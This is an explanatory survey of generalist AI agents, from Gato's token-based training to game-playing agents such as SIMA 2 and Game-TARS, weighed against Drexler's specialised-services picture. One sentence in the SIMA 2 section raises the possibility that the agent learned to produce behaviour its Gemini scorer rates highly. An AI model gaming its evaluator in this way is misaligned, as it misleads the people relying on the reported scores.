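# Generalist multi-task agents, from Gato to vision-language-action models

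## What a generalist agent is, and what would show that one model can replace many

A generalist agent is a single neural network that performs many kinds of task, including tasks in which it acts, such as pressing buttons in a video game or moving a robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented the best-known early example, Gato, a network from the AI company DeepMind that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Until then, engineers had usually built a separate network for each job, such as recognising faces, playing Go or translating.

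General models now do much of the text work that separate systems used to do. It is less clear whether the same will happen for action and control, and the answer depends a good deal on what "replace" means.

### Policies, bodies and two ways of training

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes, and any instruction it is given, to its next action. In an Atari game, the policy maps the image on the screen to a button press.

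An agent's embodiment is the body it controls, including its sensors, joints and action format. One example is the robot arm that Reed and colleagues used for stacking blocks. The agent receives two small camera images and the positions of the arm and gripper, and twenty times a second it sends back a hand velocity and a gripper command. A specialist is a model trained for one task or narrow domain, such as a network that plays only Pong.

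Behaviour cloning, one of the two main ways to train a policy, is supervised training that copies recorded actions. For example, a person steers a robot by remote control to fold a shirt, and the network learns to output the command the person gave at each moment. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise −Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_t, g), where o_t is the observation at time t, g is the instruction, a_t is the demonstrator's action, and π_θ is the probability the policy gives to that action.

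A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error instead of copying a recording. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its expected total reward, E[Σ r_t]. In a video game, the reward can be the score. The agent can in principle surpass any teacher, but it needs a great many attempts, which are much easier to run in a game than on a physical robot. Behaviour cloning avoids those attempts, but it needs a person or system that can already do the task, and its objective does not reward outperforming the demonstrator.

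### One design, or one set of weights

A network's architecture is how its parts are connected, and its weights are the numbers set during training. People call both "general", but the two claims are very different.

A team can train one architecture on Pong, then train it again from fresh weights on chess. The architecture is general, but each trained network plays only one game and uses nothing learned from the others, so fifty games would require fifty networks. Gato was general in a much stronger sense because it used the same weights for every task, and the context alone determined whether it output text, a button press or a motor command.

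Fine-tuning is an intermediate case, in which developers start from shared weights and continue training on one task, producing a separate copy of the weights for that task. Much robotics work uses this approach. *π0* (2024) presented the first robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, which users could either prompt directly or fine-tune for harder jobs. Laundry folding was one of the jobs that needed fine-tuning. The fine-tuned laundry-folding model is a specialist derived from a generalist. Whether this counts as one model replacing many depends partly on whether fine-tuned copies are counted as separate models, which is one reason to be careful about the tests.

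### The services picture

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most developed case for expecting many specialists. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues against a common picture in AI safety, in which advanced AI arrives as one powerful agent with its own goals. Drexler proposed looking at what AI systems do for people. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. He argued that a large enough collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, could cover everything people want from a general agent. He called this comprehensive AI services.

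He expected the parts to stay specialised partly because different fields share little knowledge. Organic chemistry and financial management, for example, have little to do with each other, so a learner gains little from studying them together, and separate learners can work in parallel. He also argued that extra abilities make a system less efficient. Just as a race car cannot carry a load of passengers, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, because that ability would use computation without improving the translation. He also valued parts that engineers could test separately and reuse.

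Drexler's argument about training is the most relevant to generalist agents. He asked the reader to imagine one system that provides both witty conversation and skilful driving, and to consider what inputs, outputs and objectives would train it well at both. Researchers at the time had trouble transferring skill even between similar games. He thought it more promising to link separate components that model vehicle dynamics, interpret the scene, predict what people on the road will do, and talk with the passengers about travel or philosophy.

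The cost argument seems the strongest of these, since it holds however good general models become, at least where a small network can do the job. The training argument is an empirical bet, and one of Drexler's own examples counts against it. Children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them on playgrounds, so a system that learns only from roads may never learn to expect it. Drexler concluded that a driving system should draw on a broader, separately trained model of human behaviour. But the same example could be used to argue for training a single network on roads and playgrounds together.

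He also did not rule out broad models. Good translation requires knowledge of sport, chemistry and human motives, but the task is still bounded because text goes in and text comes out. He pointed to a Google system that handled twelve language pairs with one network. It had no more parameters (278 million) than the version for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Later multilingual models improved on earlier single-pair ones. He also accepted that physical skill might require open-ended, human-like training before anyone assigned the system a bounded job. He pictured all possible tasks as a space and services as tiles that cover it, with a broader service as a larger tile.

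A robot model that clears tables and folds shirts on request could therefore fit Drexler's services picture as a single broad service, because the picture describes functions and leaves open how many networks perform them. A successful generalist would, however, weaken his forecast about how people would build the services.

Four years later, he conceded part of that forecast. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, whereas large language models now supplied translation, summaries, conversation and code from one general technology. He judged that this significantly but not decisively undercut his earlier argument that packing broad abilities into a single agent adds needless complexity. He also noted that developers still adapt these models to particular tasks with fine-tuning and prompts, and concluded that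 "generality facilitates specialization." He still expected some services, including robot control, to run on diverse architectures and training methods.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, more bluntly criticised the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, the large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt. According to the post, the report gave the impression that people would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. That is a bit harsh, because Drexler did suggest fine-tuning existing networks for neighbouring tasks, but it seems a fair description of his emphasis.

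Some researchers still favour specialised AI. The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, and that an AI system can be extremely useful without being general.

### The precedent of language

Physical Intelligence expects generalist models to replace specialised systems in robotics, as they did in language. The company argues that today's robots are narrow specialists. An industrial arm repeats the same weld in the same spot, and even that takes a lot of manual engineering. Machine learning could replace that engineering, but it needs data, and the web has far less robot experience than text. A team that wants a new skill must therefore collect data with its own robot for that application. A generalist policy trained across many robots and skills would ease the problem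 because it would need only a little data from each. As evidence that this approach can work, the company cites language models, which displaced more specialised systems at those systems' own tasks because they could draw on broad earlier training.

Reed and colleagues cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton for the claim that generic models that make better use of computation have historically tended to overtake specialised ones "eventually".

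Data is the obvious weak point in the comparison with language models. Language models could train on material already on the web, but a generalist robot model is supposed to make up for a shortage of data and itself needs a lot of data to train. The only way out of this circular problem is for experience with one robot to help another, or for knowledge from web text and images to carry over into movement. Whether either happens is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement is about this.

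Robots also lack the common format that text tasks share. A translator and a summariser both read and write text, whereas a single arm and a two-armed machine on wheels have different sensors and accept different commands. Robots also face tighter time limits. A chatbot can pause, but Physical Intelligence wanted motor commands up to fifty times a second. The company cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for machines and folding a shirt is hard, which gives some reason to doubt that success with text predicts success with physical tasks.

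The two sides are closer than they first appear, since Physical Intelligence expects users to specialise its generalist with modest amounts of data, and Drexler came to think that general models make specialising easier. They leave unsettled whether warehouse and kitchen robots will run the same weights, and whether anybody will still have to build specialists along the way.

### Four tests

"Can one model replace many?" is several questions, and a good demonstration usually answers only one of them.

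*Equal performance* means that the same weights match the specialist on the specialist's own task. Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0% is a policy that acts at random and 100% is the expert for that task. For a generalist score G, a specialist score S and a random score R, this is 100 × (G − R) / (S − R). Reaching 50% on hundreds of tasks is remarkable, but it gives no reason to retire the specialists. The comparison also has to be with a real specialist. When Physical Intelligence launched π0, it compared the model with OpenVLA and Octo, which are also general robot models. That can show which generalist is better, but not whether any of them could replace a purpose-built system.

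*Transfer* is the effect that training on other tasks has on a model's performance at a given task. The clean way to measure it is to train one network on a single task and an identical network on the same data plus data from other tasks, then compare their scores on the original task. Transfer is positive if the added tasks raise the score, and researchers call it interference if they lower it.

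*Cheap extension* means that adding a task to the generalist takes fewer resources than training a new specialist to the same standard of performance, counting demonstrations, robot time and computation. The comparison should also include the generalist's own training. If that training uses P resources, each added task uses e, and each specialist trained from scratch uses s, then the generalist uses less in total after more than P / (s − e) tasks, provided that e is smaller than s. The same generalist may therefore be worth training for a thousand tasks but not for three.

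*Independence* means that the model can do without specialists altogether. A model fails this test if it learned by copying a specialist, if it relies on one for low-level control (as when a separate network keeps a humanoid upright while the general model chooses where to walk), or if it works only when fine-tuned into a separate copy for each task.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A large enough network might match every specialist by storing the skills separately, without training on one task improving performance on any other. The twelve-pair translator saved a lot of capacity, but scoring close to the single-pair models does not show that training on French improved its Japanese. Conversely, joint training may greatly improve performance on a task with twenty demonstrations and still leave the model far below a specialist trained on a million attempts by reinforcement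 learning.

A generalist can be easy to extend to new jobs even if the operator still depends entirely on specialists. If each job takes an afternoon of fine-tuning and produces a separate model, the generalist has saved work, but the operator now has many models to maintain. That outcome would fit the services picture fairly well.

A generalist that performs as well as specialists may still depend on them. Gato learned its simulated control tasks from demonstrations by specialist agents, most of them trained with reinforcement learning. Even if Gato had matched every specialist, somebody would still have had to train them first, so it would have replaced them in use but not in development. A model that learned only from human demonstrators would not need these specialists, though it might still fail at a task, for example by dropping a shirt.

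A company that runs robots cares about equal performance and the cost of adding the next task, and may not mind where the demonstrations came from. For Drexler's forecast, however, independence is the harder and more informative test, because a generalist that keeps needing specialists adds to the world of services rather than replacing it.

### Timeline

Gato appeared in 2022, followed by PaLM-E and RT-2 in 2023. Octo, OpenVLA and π0 came out in 2024, and Gemini Robotics in 2025. By 2026 the field also included world-action models, which predict future video or states together with a robot's actions.

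## Gato: every task as one sequence of tokens

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and its designers trained it in much the same way as those models. A language model learns to predict the next token in a sequence, where tokens are numbered fragments of text. Reed and colleagues also turned camera images, joint angles and button presses into tokens, so that one network could learn all of them by the same method. The full model had 1.18 billion parameters, which was small even in 2022, when Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion.

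### Turning images and movements into tokens

A standard tool splits text into fragments from a fixed list of 32,000, each numbered from 0 to 31,999. Button presses are already whole numbers, so Gato uses them unchanged. The same number can therefore stand for a text fragment or a button press, and only the surrounding sequence distinguishes the two.

Gato splits an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order from the top left. A small image network converts each patch directly into a vector, the list of values that the transformer works on, without first assigning it a number. Text and action tokens do have numbers, which Gato uses to find their vectors in a lookup table. A patch counts as a token only because it occupies one place in the sequence.

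Joint angles, speeds and forces take continuous values, and some sensors produce far larger numbers than others. Gato first compresses these readings with mu-law encoding, a formula from telephone engineering that gives small values more room than large ones:

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(μ|x| + 1) / log(μM + 1), with μ = 100 and M = 256

Here sgn(x) is the sign of the reading. The result lies between −1 and 1 for readings between −256 and 256, and the software clips results outside that range. It then divides the range into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin number so that these tokens don't overlap with the text tokens. For example, a reading of 1.0 gives F = 0.455, which falls in bin 744 and becomes token 32,744. A bin covers about 0.0002 units of the reading near zero and about 5 units near 256. Motor commands already lie between −1 and 1, so the software bins them without compression,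 which gives each command 1,024 possible levels.

The time steps appear in chronological order. Within each step, the observation comes first, then a separator, then the action. A recorded game of Pong becomes something like a long document that alternates between screens and button presses.

### The training objective

Reed and colleagues trained the network to predict the next token, but they counted its errors on only some of the tokens. For a batch of sequences b, each with positions l = 1 to L, the loss is

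L(θ) = −Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

where s_l is the token at position l of sequence b, and the mask m(b, l) is 1 if that token is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. Images and joint readings go into the network as context, and it pays no penalty for failing to predict them. On control data this is the behaviour-cloning loss from the first section, with recent history added to the observation. An action with several parts, such as a velocity in three directions, takes several tokens, and the network predicts each part given the ones before it.

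Because of the mask, Gato does not learn to predict what the camera will show next, a capability that later world-action models add. The loss also contains no reward, so it treats good and bad recorded actions alike, and the quality of the policy depends heavily on the quality of the recordings. Reed and colleagues therefore filtered the data in several environments, keeping only episodes that scored at least 80% of the best performance the recording agent could sustain.

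Control data made up about 85% of the training mix, and text and images made up the rest. Training ran for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and took about four days on a large block of Google's TPU chips.

### Prompts and the action loop

Many control tasks look identical at the start. A simulated arm may face the same objects whether it has to push one or lift it. Reed and colleagues used demonstrations, rather than identification numbers, to distinguish tasks. In training, 25% of the sequences began with a piece of another episode by the same agent on the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of the episode, where the finished result is visible, and half from anywhere in it.

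An operator normally starts Gato with part of a successful demonstration, up to 1,024 tokens. The software then tokenises an observation from the environment and appends it to the sequence. Gato generates an action one token at a time until it has as many tokens as that environment requires, and the software converts them into a button press or a motor command. The environment advances one step and returns a new observation. According to DeepMind (2022), Gato's input always includes all earlier observations and actions within a window of 1,024 tokens.

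That window is short for a robot. The block-stacking arm has two cameras, each producing an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Each image is split into 8 × 8 = 64 patches, so the two cameras use 128 tokens per step, and eight steps of images alone would fill the window. Joint readings, the separator and the action also take up tokens, so at most seven whole steps fit. At 20 steps a second, that is about a third of a second of a twenty-second episode. Reed and colleagues found it useful at run time to carry over some of the network's earlier internal results, which extends its memory slightly beyond the window.

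On the physical arm, Gato had even less context. According to an appendix to the paper, the full model was too slow with the normal window, so the team cut the context to a single step. They also changed the sampling so that the network produced all parts of a robot action in one pass. Even so, it exceeded its 50-millisecond limit by about 10 milliseconds. The seven-step figure therefore describes the training window, and the real robot effectively acted only on the current step. A context of one step would also leave no room for a demonstration. This probably did little harm in the basic stacking test, because every stacking recording in the training set had the same goal of putting a red block on a blue block.

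### Where the recordings came from

Other AI systems or scripts produced nearly all of Gato's control data.

| Domain | Tasks | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab (3D mazes and puzzles) | 254 | One reinforcement learning agent trained on 18 tasks |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies), in four versions | 110 | Reinforcement learning agents |
| Atari, standard and extended sets | 79 | A reinforcement learning agent for each game |
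| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 46 | A scripted bot |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | Reinforcement learning agents |
| Modular RL (walking bodies of varied shape) | 38 | Reinforcement learning agents |
| Procgen (generated arcade games) | 16 | Reinforcement learning agents |
| Block stacking, Sokoban and others | 8 | Mixed, mostly trained agents |

For the Atari data, a separate agent played each game for 200 million steps while the team saved a sample of its episodes. The real-robot stacking data came from an agent that learned in simulation and then ran on the physical arm.

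This reliance on specialists makes Gato harder to extend to new tasks, as well as less independent. If the demonstrations for a new task must come from a specialist trained for it, adding the task takes at least as many resources as training that specialist, so the generalist never reaches the break-even point from the first section, however many tasks it covers.

There are some things to say on the other side. The loss does not depend on who produced a recording, and human demonstrations work just as well, as a later stacking experiment showed. The DeepMind Lab recordings did not need 254 specialists either, since a single agent supplied them all and had trained on only a small fraction of the tasks. The BabyAI bot solves its levels using information that an ordinary player does not have. Gato had to manage with the normal observations, so there it did more than store a copy of a program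 that people could have run anyway. (In Meta-World, though, Gato itself had access to the simulator's internal state.)

Even so, Gato clearly fails the independence test for control.

### Scores against specialists

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and reported that it passed half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. However, their list of datasets has only 596 control tasks, and the total reaches 604 only if it includes eight text and image datasets, which have no expert to compare against. The share is about three quarters with either total.

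The mix of tasks matters more. DeepMind Lab supplies 254 of the 596 tasks, and the "expert" agent there had trained on only 18 of them, so half its score may be easy to reach on some of the others. The 110 Control Suite entries are largely versions of the same 30 or so tasks, with joint readings or camera images as input, or with randomised bodies. The headline number therefore overstates the variety of tasks.

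Passing 50% of the expert score also doesn't mean matching the expert. On Meta-World, Gato passed 50% of the expert score on 44 of 45 tasks and 80% on 35, but it passed 90% on only three. A 79-million-parameter network with the same design, trained only on Meta-World, averaged a 96.6% success rate across all 50 of the benchmark's tasks. Success rate and percentage of expert score are different measures, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but a network one-fifteenth the size of Gato was clearly enough for that domain.

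The cleanest comparison is on Atari, where Gato reached the average human score on 23 games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same design and size on only the 51 standard Atari games, and it beat the average human on 44. The agents that made the training recordings had also fallen short of human level on the other seven, so by this measure the Atari-only model did about as well as its data allowed. Gato's lower result is unlikely to be due to seeing too little Atari, which made up 9.5% of its training mix, or roughly forty passes through the recordings. It seems more likely that the other tasks interfered by competing for the network's limited capacity.

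Reed and colleagues replied that they had deliberately kept Gato small enough to control a real robot in real time, and that a larger version might close the gap. Their scaling test gives this some support. Across models with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, average performance on the training tasks rose with size for the same amount of data. But their reply also implies a drawback of using one network for everything. The robot's 50-millisecond deadline limited the size of the model that also had to chat and caption photographs, even though captions aren't needed that quickly. Separate services would not have to share that limit.

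Gato's results look better on BabyAI. On BossLevel, the hardest task, it scored 75%, against 77% and 90% for two published systems trained on that level alone. Those systems used a million demonstrations, while Gato had about 100,000 for each level. Training on the other 45 levels may have partly made up for Gato's smaller number of demonstrations, but the systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

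Gato came closest to matching a specialist on the real robot. It was tested on five sets of block shapes that were absent from its training data, with 200 attempts on each. Gato stacked the blocks 50.2% of the time, compared with 49% for a single-task behaviour-cloning policy from earlier work. The 1.2-point gap is well within the noise, so this is a tie. Gato's results varied a lot by shape, from 24.5% on the hardest set to 76.5% on the easiest. An earlier version of Gato that trained on the test shapes also roughly tied on average, at 75.6% against 74.6%, though it did much worse on one set, at 58% against 75.6%.

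Gato could chat, but much worse than the language models of its day. Reed and colleagues called its dialogue and captioning "rudimentary" and offered samples instead of benchmark scores. Its replies were usually on topic but often shallow or wrong. In one printed exchange, it named Marseille as the capital of France.

### Learning tasks outside the training set

Reed and colleagues hoped Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in the prompt, much as a language model can from a few examples. But a useful demonstration, once tokenised, did not fit in the context window, so every new task required fine-tuning and a separate copy of the weights.

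To test whether broad training at least made fine-tuning easier, the team held back four tasks and compared how well four models could be fine-tuned on them. One model had trained on all the remaining data, one only on data from the same domain as the new task, one only on text and images, and one had no earlier training. The team used the 364-million-parameter size to save computation.

On two tasks without camera images, swinging up a pole on a cart and a Meta-World assembly task, the model trained on all the data did best and the same-domain model came second. Training on text and images alone didn't help on the pole task and hurt performance on the assembly task. On a DeepMind Lab apple-collecting task, the same-domain model came close to the maximum score, and adding the remaining data brought no visible improvement. Text and images did help on this task, possibly because its scenes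 look fairly natural.

In Atari Boxing, by contrast, the network with no pretraining seemed to do better than every pretrained one. Reed and colleagues suggested that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. That may be right, but the rest of the data included dozens of other Atari games, so the difference would have to be quite specific to Boxing. Narrower training also did better in simulated block stacking, where same-domain data gave better results than the full mix.

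Transfer in Gato therefore occurred mostly between related tasks, while distant tasks added little or did harm. This suggests that someone who wants one new skill would do better with a model trained on a family of similar tasks, which is much closer to a broad service than to a single agent for everything.

To teach Gato a new goal on the real robot, putting a blue block on a green block, the team collected 500 demonstrations in two hours and 45 minutes. A person steered the arm with a 3D mouse. After fine-tuning on these recordings and some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%).

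This is good evidence that a pretrained policy can be extended with little additional training, here using a human's demonstrations of the new real-robot skill. It is much weaker evidence that training on many different tasks helps, because Gato had already trained on about 15,000 successful real stacking episodes and 387,000 simulated ones, while the comparison network was trained from scratch. A model pretrained only on stacking would have been a fairer comparison, and given the simulated results, it might well have done better than Gato.

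In another fine-tuning test, Gato matched the agent that had produced its stacking data after only ten episodes of practice on the test shapes, and did better after 100 or 1,000. That agent had not trained on those shapes, so the result shows how much a little practice on the right objects helps, but not how Gato would compare with an expert that had the same practice.

### The argument over scale

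Reactions to Gato in May 2022 included claims that went well beyond what these experiments could settle. Tristan Greene, a journalist at The Next Web, compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, and described it as a bundle of narrow models. Nando de Freitas, a DeepMind researcher and one of Gato's authors, replied on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He thought the remaining work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broad and resourceful as a person, was to make models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster at sampling, with better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data.

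Greene's description is wrong as engineering, since Gato has one set of weights and no separate models to take out. It is fairly accurate about what the network could do, because a console gains nothing on one game from storing another, and Gato's gains across domains were small. Unlike a console, though, Gato did benefit from the wider data when it was fine-tuned on the held-out pole task. When Reed and colleagues plotted the network's internal representations, that task was close to a related one from the same suite.

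The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied to de Freitas in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He accepted that Gato could do things across text, images and action that no earlier system had done, but he thought it was unreliable, like other large models. His examples included an image generator that failed to draw a red cube on top of a blue one. He argued that a strategy that solves some problems is not guaranteed to solve the rest, and that AI would need ideas from the study of human thought. He also quoted Murray Shanahan of DeepMind, who found very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would produce human-level generalisation.

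*Gato's Generalisation*, a post by Oliver Sourbut, made a narrower argument that is harder to dismiss. Sourbut expected major advances in general agents within a decade or two but did not think Gato was a step towards them. Although he wrote as a devil's advocate, the results on held-out tasks mostly support his argument.

De Freitas claimed more for scale than Gato's results supported. Larger models learned the training tasks better and adapted to stacking with fewer episodes, so size clearly helped. But the tests covered only three sizes, and they did not show that text would start to help a robot arm if the network grew. Scaling was also limited in practice, because a larger network would have missed the robot's deadline by more, and collecting a hundred times more control data would have required other agents to play much more.

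His full list was better than his slogan. It included memory, sampling speed and new sources of data, which are where Gato fell short, and a critical reader of the paper would have listed much the same items. But "innovative data" and "smarter memory" cover nearly any advance that anyone might make, so it is hard to see what result could have counted against the list.

Marcus was right that Gato gave little support to the claim, although most of his evidence came from systems that draw or describe pictures and had little to do with control. Parts of his case would also be difficult to defend now, such as his 2022 statement that no AI was remotely close to reading an arbitrary text with real comprehension. In a follow-up essay, he acknowledged that bigger models had kept doing more impressive things but insisted that past gains did not guarantee future ones. He added that de Freitas had never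 replied.

Marcus later used de Freitas's tweet in Fortune (2025) to illustrate a premise on which investors had spent about half a trillion dollars, and in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* he declared himself vindicated. He is a party to the dispute, which by then mostly concerned language models and AGI. Gato's results cannot settle that dispute, but they do bear on the smaller question of whether a network that plays Atari gets better at stacking blocks. In 2022 there was little sign that it did.

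## Playing many games through one set of controls

Gato used one network for all its tasks, but each environment still had its own action format. Later developers gave their agents the controls people use. The agent receives the screen image and outputs key presses and mouse movements, or gamepad inputs. In most of these systems, a person gives the goal in words, such as "chop down a tree".

### Pixels in, key presses out

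Google DeepMind's agent SIMA 2 plays many games through one set of keyboard and mouse controls. According to the SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent receives 720p video frames and can use 96 keys, mouse clicks and relative mouse movements, with no access to the game's internal state. Its core language model writes commands as text in a fixed format, and ordinary software converts them into key presses.

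One such command in *GTAGym* (2026), a test environment for large commercial games, moves the mouse 120 pixels right and 30 up, then holds W for one second while pressing Space for a tenth of a second. In many 3D games, this would turn the view, walk forward and jump. Agents built for office software often simplify these inputs by jumping the cursor straight to a button. *Lumine* (2025), from the research group ByteDance Seed, points out that such simplified inputs fail in 3D games, where moving the mouse turns the camera and tapping a key can do something different from holding it.

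These controls let one network try a game it has never seen without added outputs or retraining. In the policy π(a | o, g), the set of possible actions a is the same for every PC game, and each observation o is an image. Game designers also reuse conventions, such as pressing W to walk, so habits learned in one game often carry over to another. Text on the screen helps too. In The Gunk, a game outside its training data, SIMA 2 used the on-screen words ABSORB and HOLD to infer that it should hold the left mouse button to operate a suction tool.

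Mouse sensitivity, however, differs between games and players, so the same movement may turn the camera by different amounts. *D2E* (2025) studied a related problem with a network that labels recordings of games rather than playing them, inferring the player's keyboard and mouse inputs from the video. On Battlefield 6, which was new to the network, it identified keyboard actions with 63% accuracy, about as well as or slightly better than a network trained on a single game. Its estimates of the size of mouse movements improved significantly after it adapted to a short stretch of labelled play.

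Access to the controls also doesn't guarantee skill. The SIMA Team gave ordinary Gemini models the same controls without training them on gameplay, and put considerable work into the prompts. The smaller model, Flash-Lite, succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger, Pro, on 7.0%.

Raw controls are harder to learn than commands designed for a particular kind of software. *Game-TARS* (2025), also from ByteDance Seed, found that raw controls did worse in Minecraft when training data was scarce. Their advantage was that recordings from any game could go into the same training set. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised Minecraft success from 42% to 65%, and adding image-and-text data and recordings of other software tasks raised it to 72%. Other tasks helped much more here than they did in Gato, although some of the gain may come simply from more training.

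### Broad agents from 2022 to 2024

Researchers had already trained single networks on many games before human controls became common. Multi-Game Decision Transformer (2022) was trained on 41 Atari games and fine-tuned on five held-out games, according to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) lists its Atari score as 85% of expert performance and classes it as a specialist because it trained only on Atari. However, it played all the training games with one set of weights, so it was a generalist within a narrow family of games.

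It learned through offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recordings and their rewards. Unlike Gato's training, this method can distinguish good play from bad, so imperfect recordings are still useful.

In 2024, Quentin Gallouédec and colleagues trained another multi-purpose transformer, "Jack of all trades, master of some", on a large set of tasks. Most agents from this period could likewise do many tasks but did only some of them well.

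Szot and colleagues, at Apple and Georgia Tech, went further with the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA). They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on 2.2 million recordings from robot arms, mobile robots, navigation, games and Android apps. GEA writes discrete actions as words, such as "right", and continuous motor commands as learned tokens, so it does not use one set of controls for everything. A prompt specifies which body it controls. The researchers tested GEA on 11 benchmarks with about 246 distinct settings in total.

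| Benchmark | Settings | GEA | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (simulated arm) | 45 | 94.7% | 84% |
| CALVIN (simulated arm) | 34 | 90.0% | 92.2%, with 3D camera data |
| ManiSkill (simulated arm) | 5 | 13.6% | 47.8% |
| Habitat Pick (mobile robot) | 20 | 82.5% | 81.0%, with simulator data |
| Habitat navigation | 10 | 62.5% | 72% |
| LangR (household planning) | 10 | 50.0% | 51% |
| Procgen games | 16 | 44.0% of expert | 25% of expert |
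| Atari games | 44 | 32.7% of expert | 85% of expert |

On AndroidControl, which tests the use of phone apps, GEA scored 57.3%. GPT-4o, another general model, scored 45% with help from a tool that labels items on the screen.

By the test of equal performance, GEA did well on several robot benchmarks but poorly on Atari, where it barely passed Gato's 31%. Szot and colleagues used no reinforcement learning on Atari, but on Procgen it raised GEA's score from 36.1% to 44.0%. GEA beat a published specialist on Procgen but scored less than half as well as the expert, so how good its result looks depends heavily on which one it is compared with.

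Like Gato, GEA still needed specialist reinforcement learning agents, each trained on one game, to produce its Atari and Procgen recordings.

### SIMA and the human baseline

An agent that uses human controls can avoid that dependence, because anyone who can play a game can supply demonstrations in the agent's format. Google DeepMind (2024) took this approach with the first SIMA, an agent that followed short instructions in several commercial games. The company described it as a shift away from mastering individual games and said high scores were not the aim.

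The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 on seven commercial games, including Valheim and No Man's Sky, and three research simulators. People produced most of the data. In one arrangement, one person gave live instructions while another carried them out, so each instruction preceded the actions it described. A larger Gemini model then added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of recordings. After supervised training on this data, the team used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success could be checked automatically.

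In the training games, SIMA 2 had about twice the success rate of its predecessor and came close to experienced human players, though it still struggled with combat. The human players played under the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. The small gap between SIMA 2 and the human players is therefore partly due to time limits that favour fast inputs.

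The results on games new to the agent are more informative. The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 kinds of Minecraft task. It beat the first SIMA by more than ten percentage points in each game, and it completed 26 of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, while the first SIMA completed two. On a subset of the tasks, people new to these games succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a first-time player.

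The human baseline is low because the team counted only first attempts, since people stopped being true beginners within two or three tasks. A player with an hour's experience would be much harder to match.

SIMA 2 can also improve with practice. In one experiment in the game ASKA, it attempted a fixed set of tasks, a Gemini model scored the attempts, and the team trained the agent on the results. It succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks at first, but eventually passed the success threshold on all of them. Its final average score was higher than that of people who had played for several hours. This is a promising way to extend an agent without new demonstrations, but the same Gemini model supplied both the training signal and the reported scores, so the agent may have partly learned to produce behavior that this model scores highly.

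The language model gives SIMA 2 knowledge that it would learn only slowly from gameplay alone. The first SIMA had learned language only from game annotations. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French and Mandarin, although all its gameplay instructions were in English, and it could work out that a house "colored like a ripe tomato" was the red one. However, training on games lowered the model's scores in other areas, with relative declines from the original Gemini model of 8.4% in coding, 15.4% in mathematics and 19.5% in science. The SIMA Team called the losses in mathematics and science modest, but the loss of nearly a fifth in science seems too large for that description.

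Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* (2025) claims the agent shows that one model can unify the capabilities of many specialised systems. The main tests don't establish this, because they compare SIMA 2 only with its predecessor, untuned Gemini models and people. A fair test would also include an agent trained with similar effort on Valheim alone. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called the work an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to train systems on multiple games had not succeeded.

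### Many games or one game in depth

ByteDance Seed trained Game-TARS on more than 20,000 hours of human play across about 500 games, along with text, images and recordings of other computer tasks. It then compared the model with specialists on a benchmark of more than 800 Minecraft tasks. The small version of Game-TARS succeeded on 72.0% of exploration and object tasks, 55.4% of menu tasks and 66.1% of combat tasks. The best rival scores in those categories were 42.1%, 36.7% and 31.9%, from agents that ByteDance Seed describes as trained only on Minecraft.

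Among these game agents, this is probably the best evidence that a generalist can beat specialists at their own tasks. But breadth of training was not the only difference, since the Game-TARS model also started from a different language model and had far more data. A version that started from an openly available model and trained only on games scored 50.4%, 39.1% and 38.1%, a much smaller lead. None of the agents compared was a top Minecraft player.

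ByteDance Seed tested Game-TARS on four unseen browser games and compared its scores with those of at least four people who had never played them. The agent beat the newcomers' best scores in a jumping game and a flying game. Each of its scores was the best of at least five runs, and the games paused while it computed its next action, an advantage the human players did not have.

Reasoning in words raised the model's scores in some games and lowered them in others. When the model had to reason before every action, its score in the number puzzle 2048 rose from 445 to 986, but its score in the shooter Doom fell from 13.2 to 7.2. Its reasoning sometimes led it to conclude wrongly that it had already reached a goal. Reasoning only at selected moments kept most of the gain in 2048, with a score of 924, and reduced the loss in Doom, with a score of 11.5.

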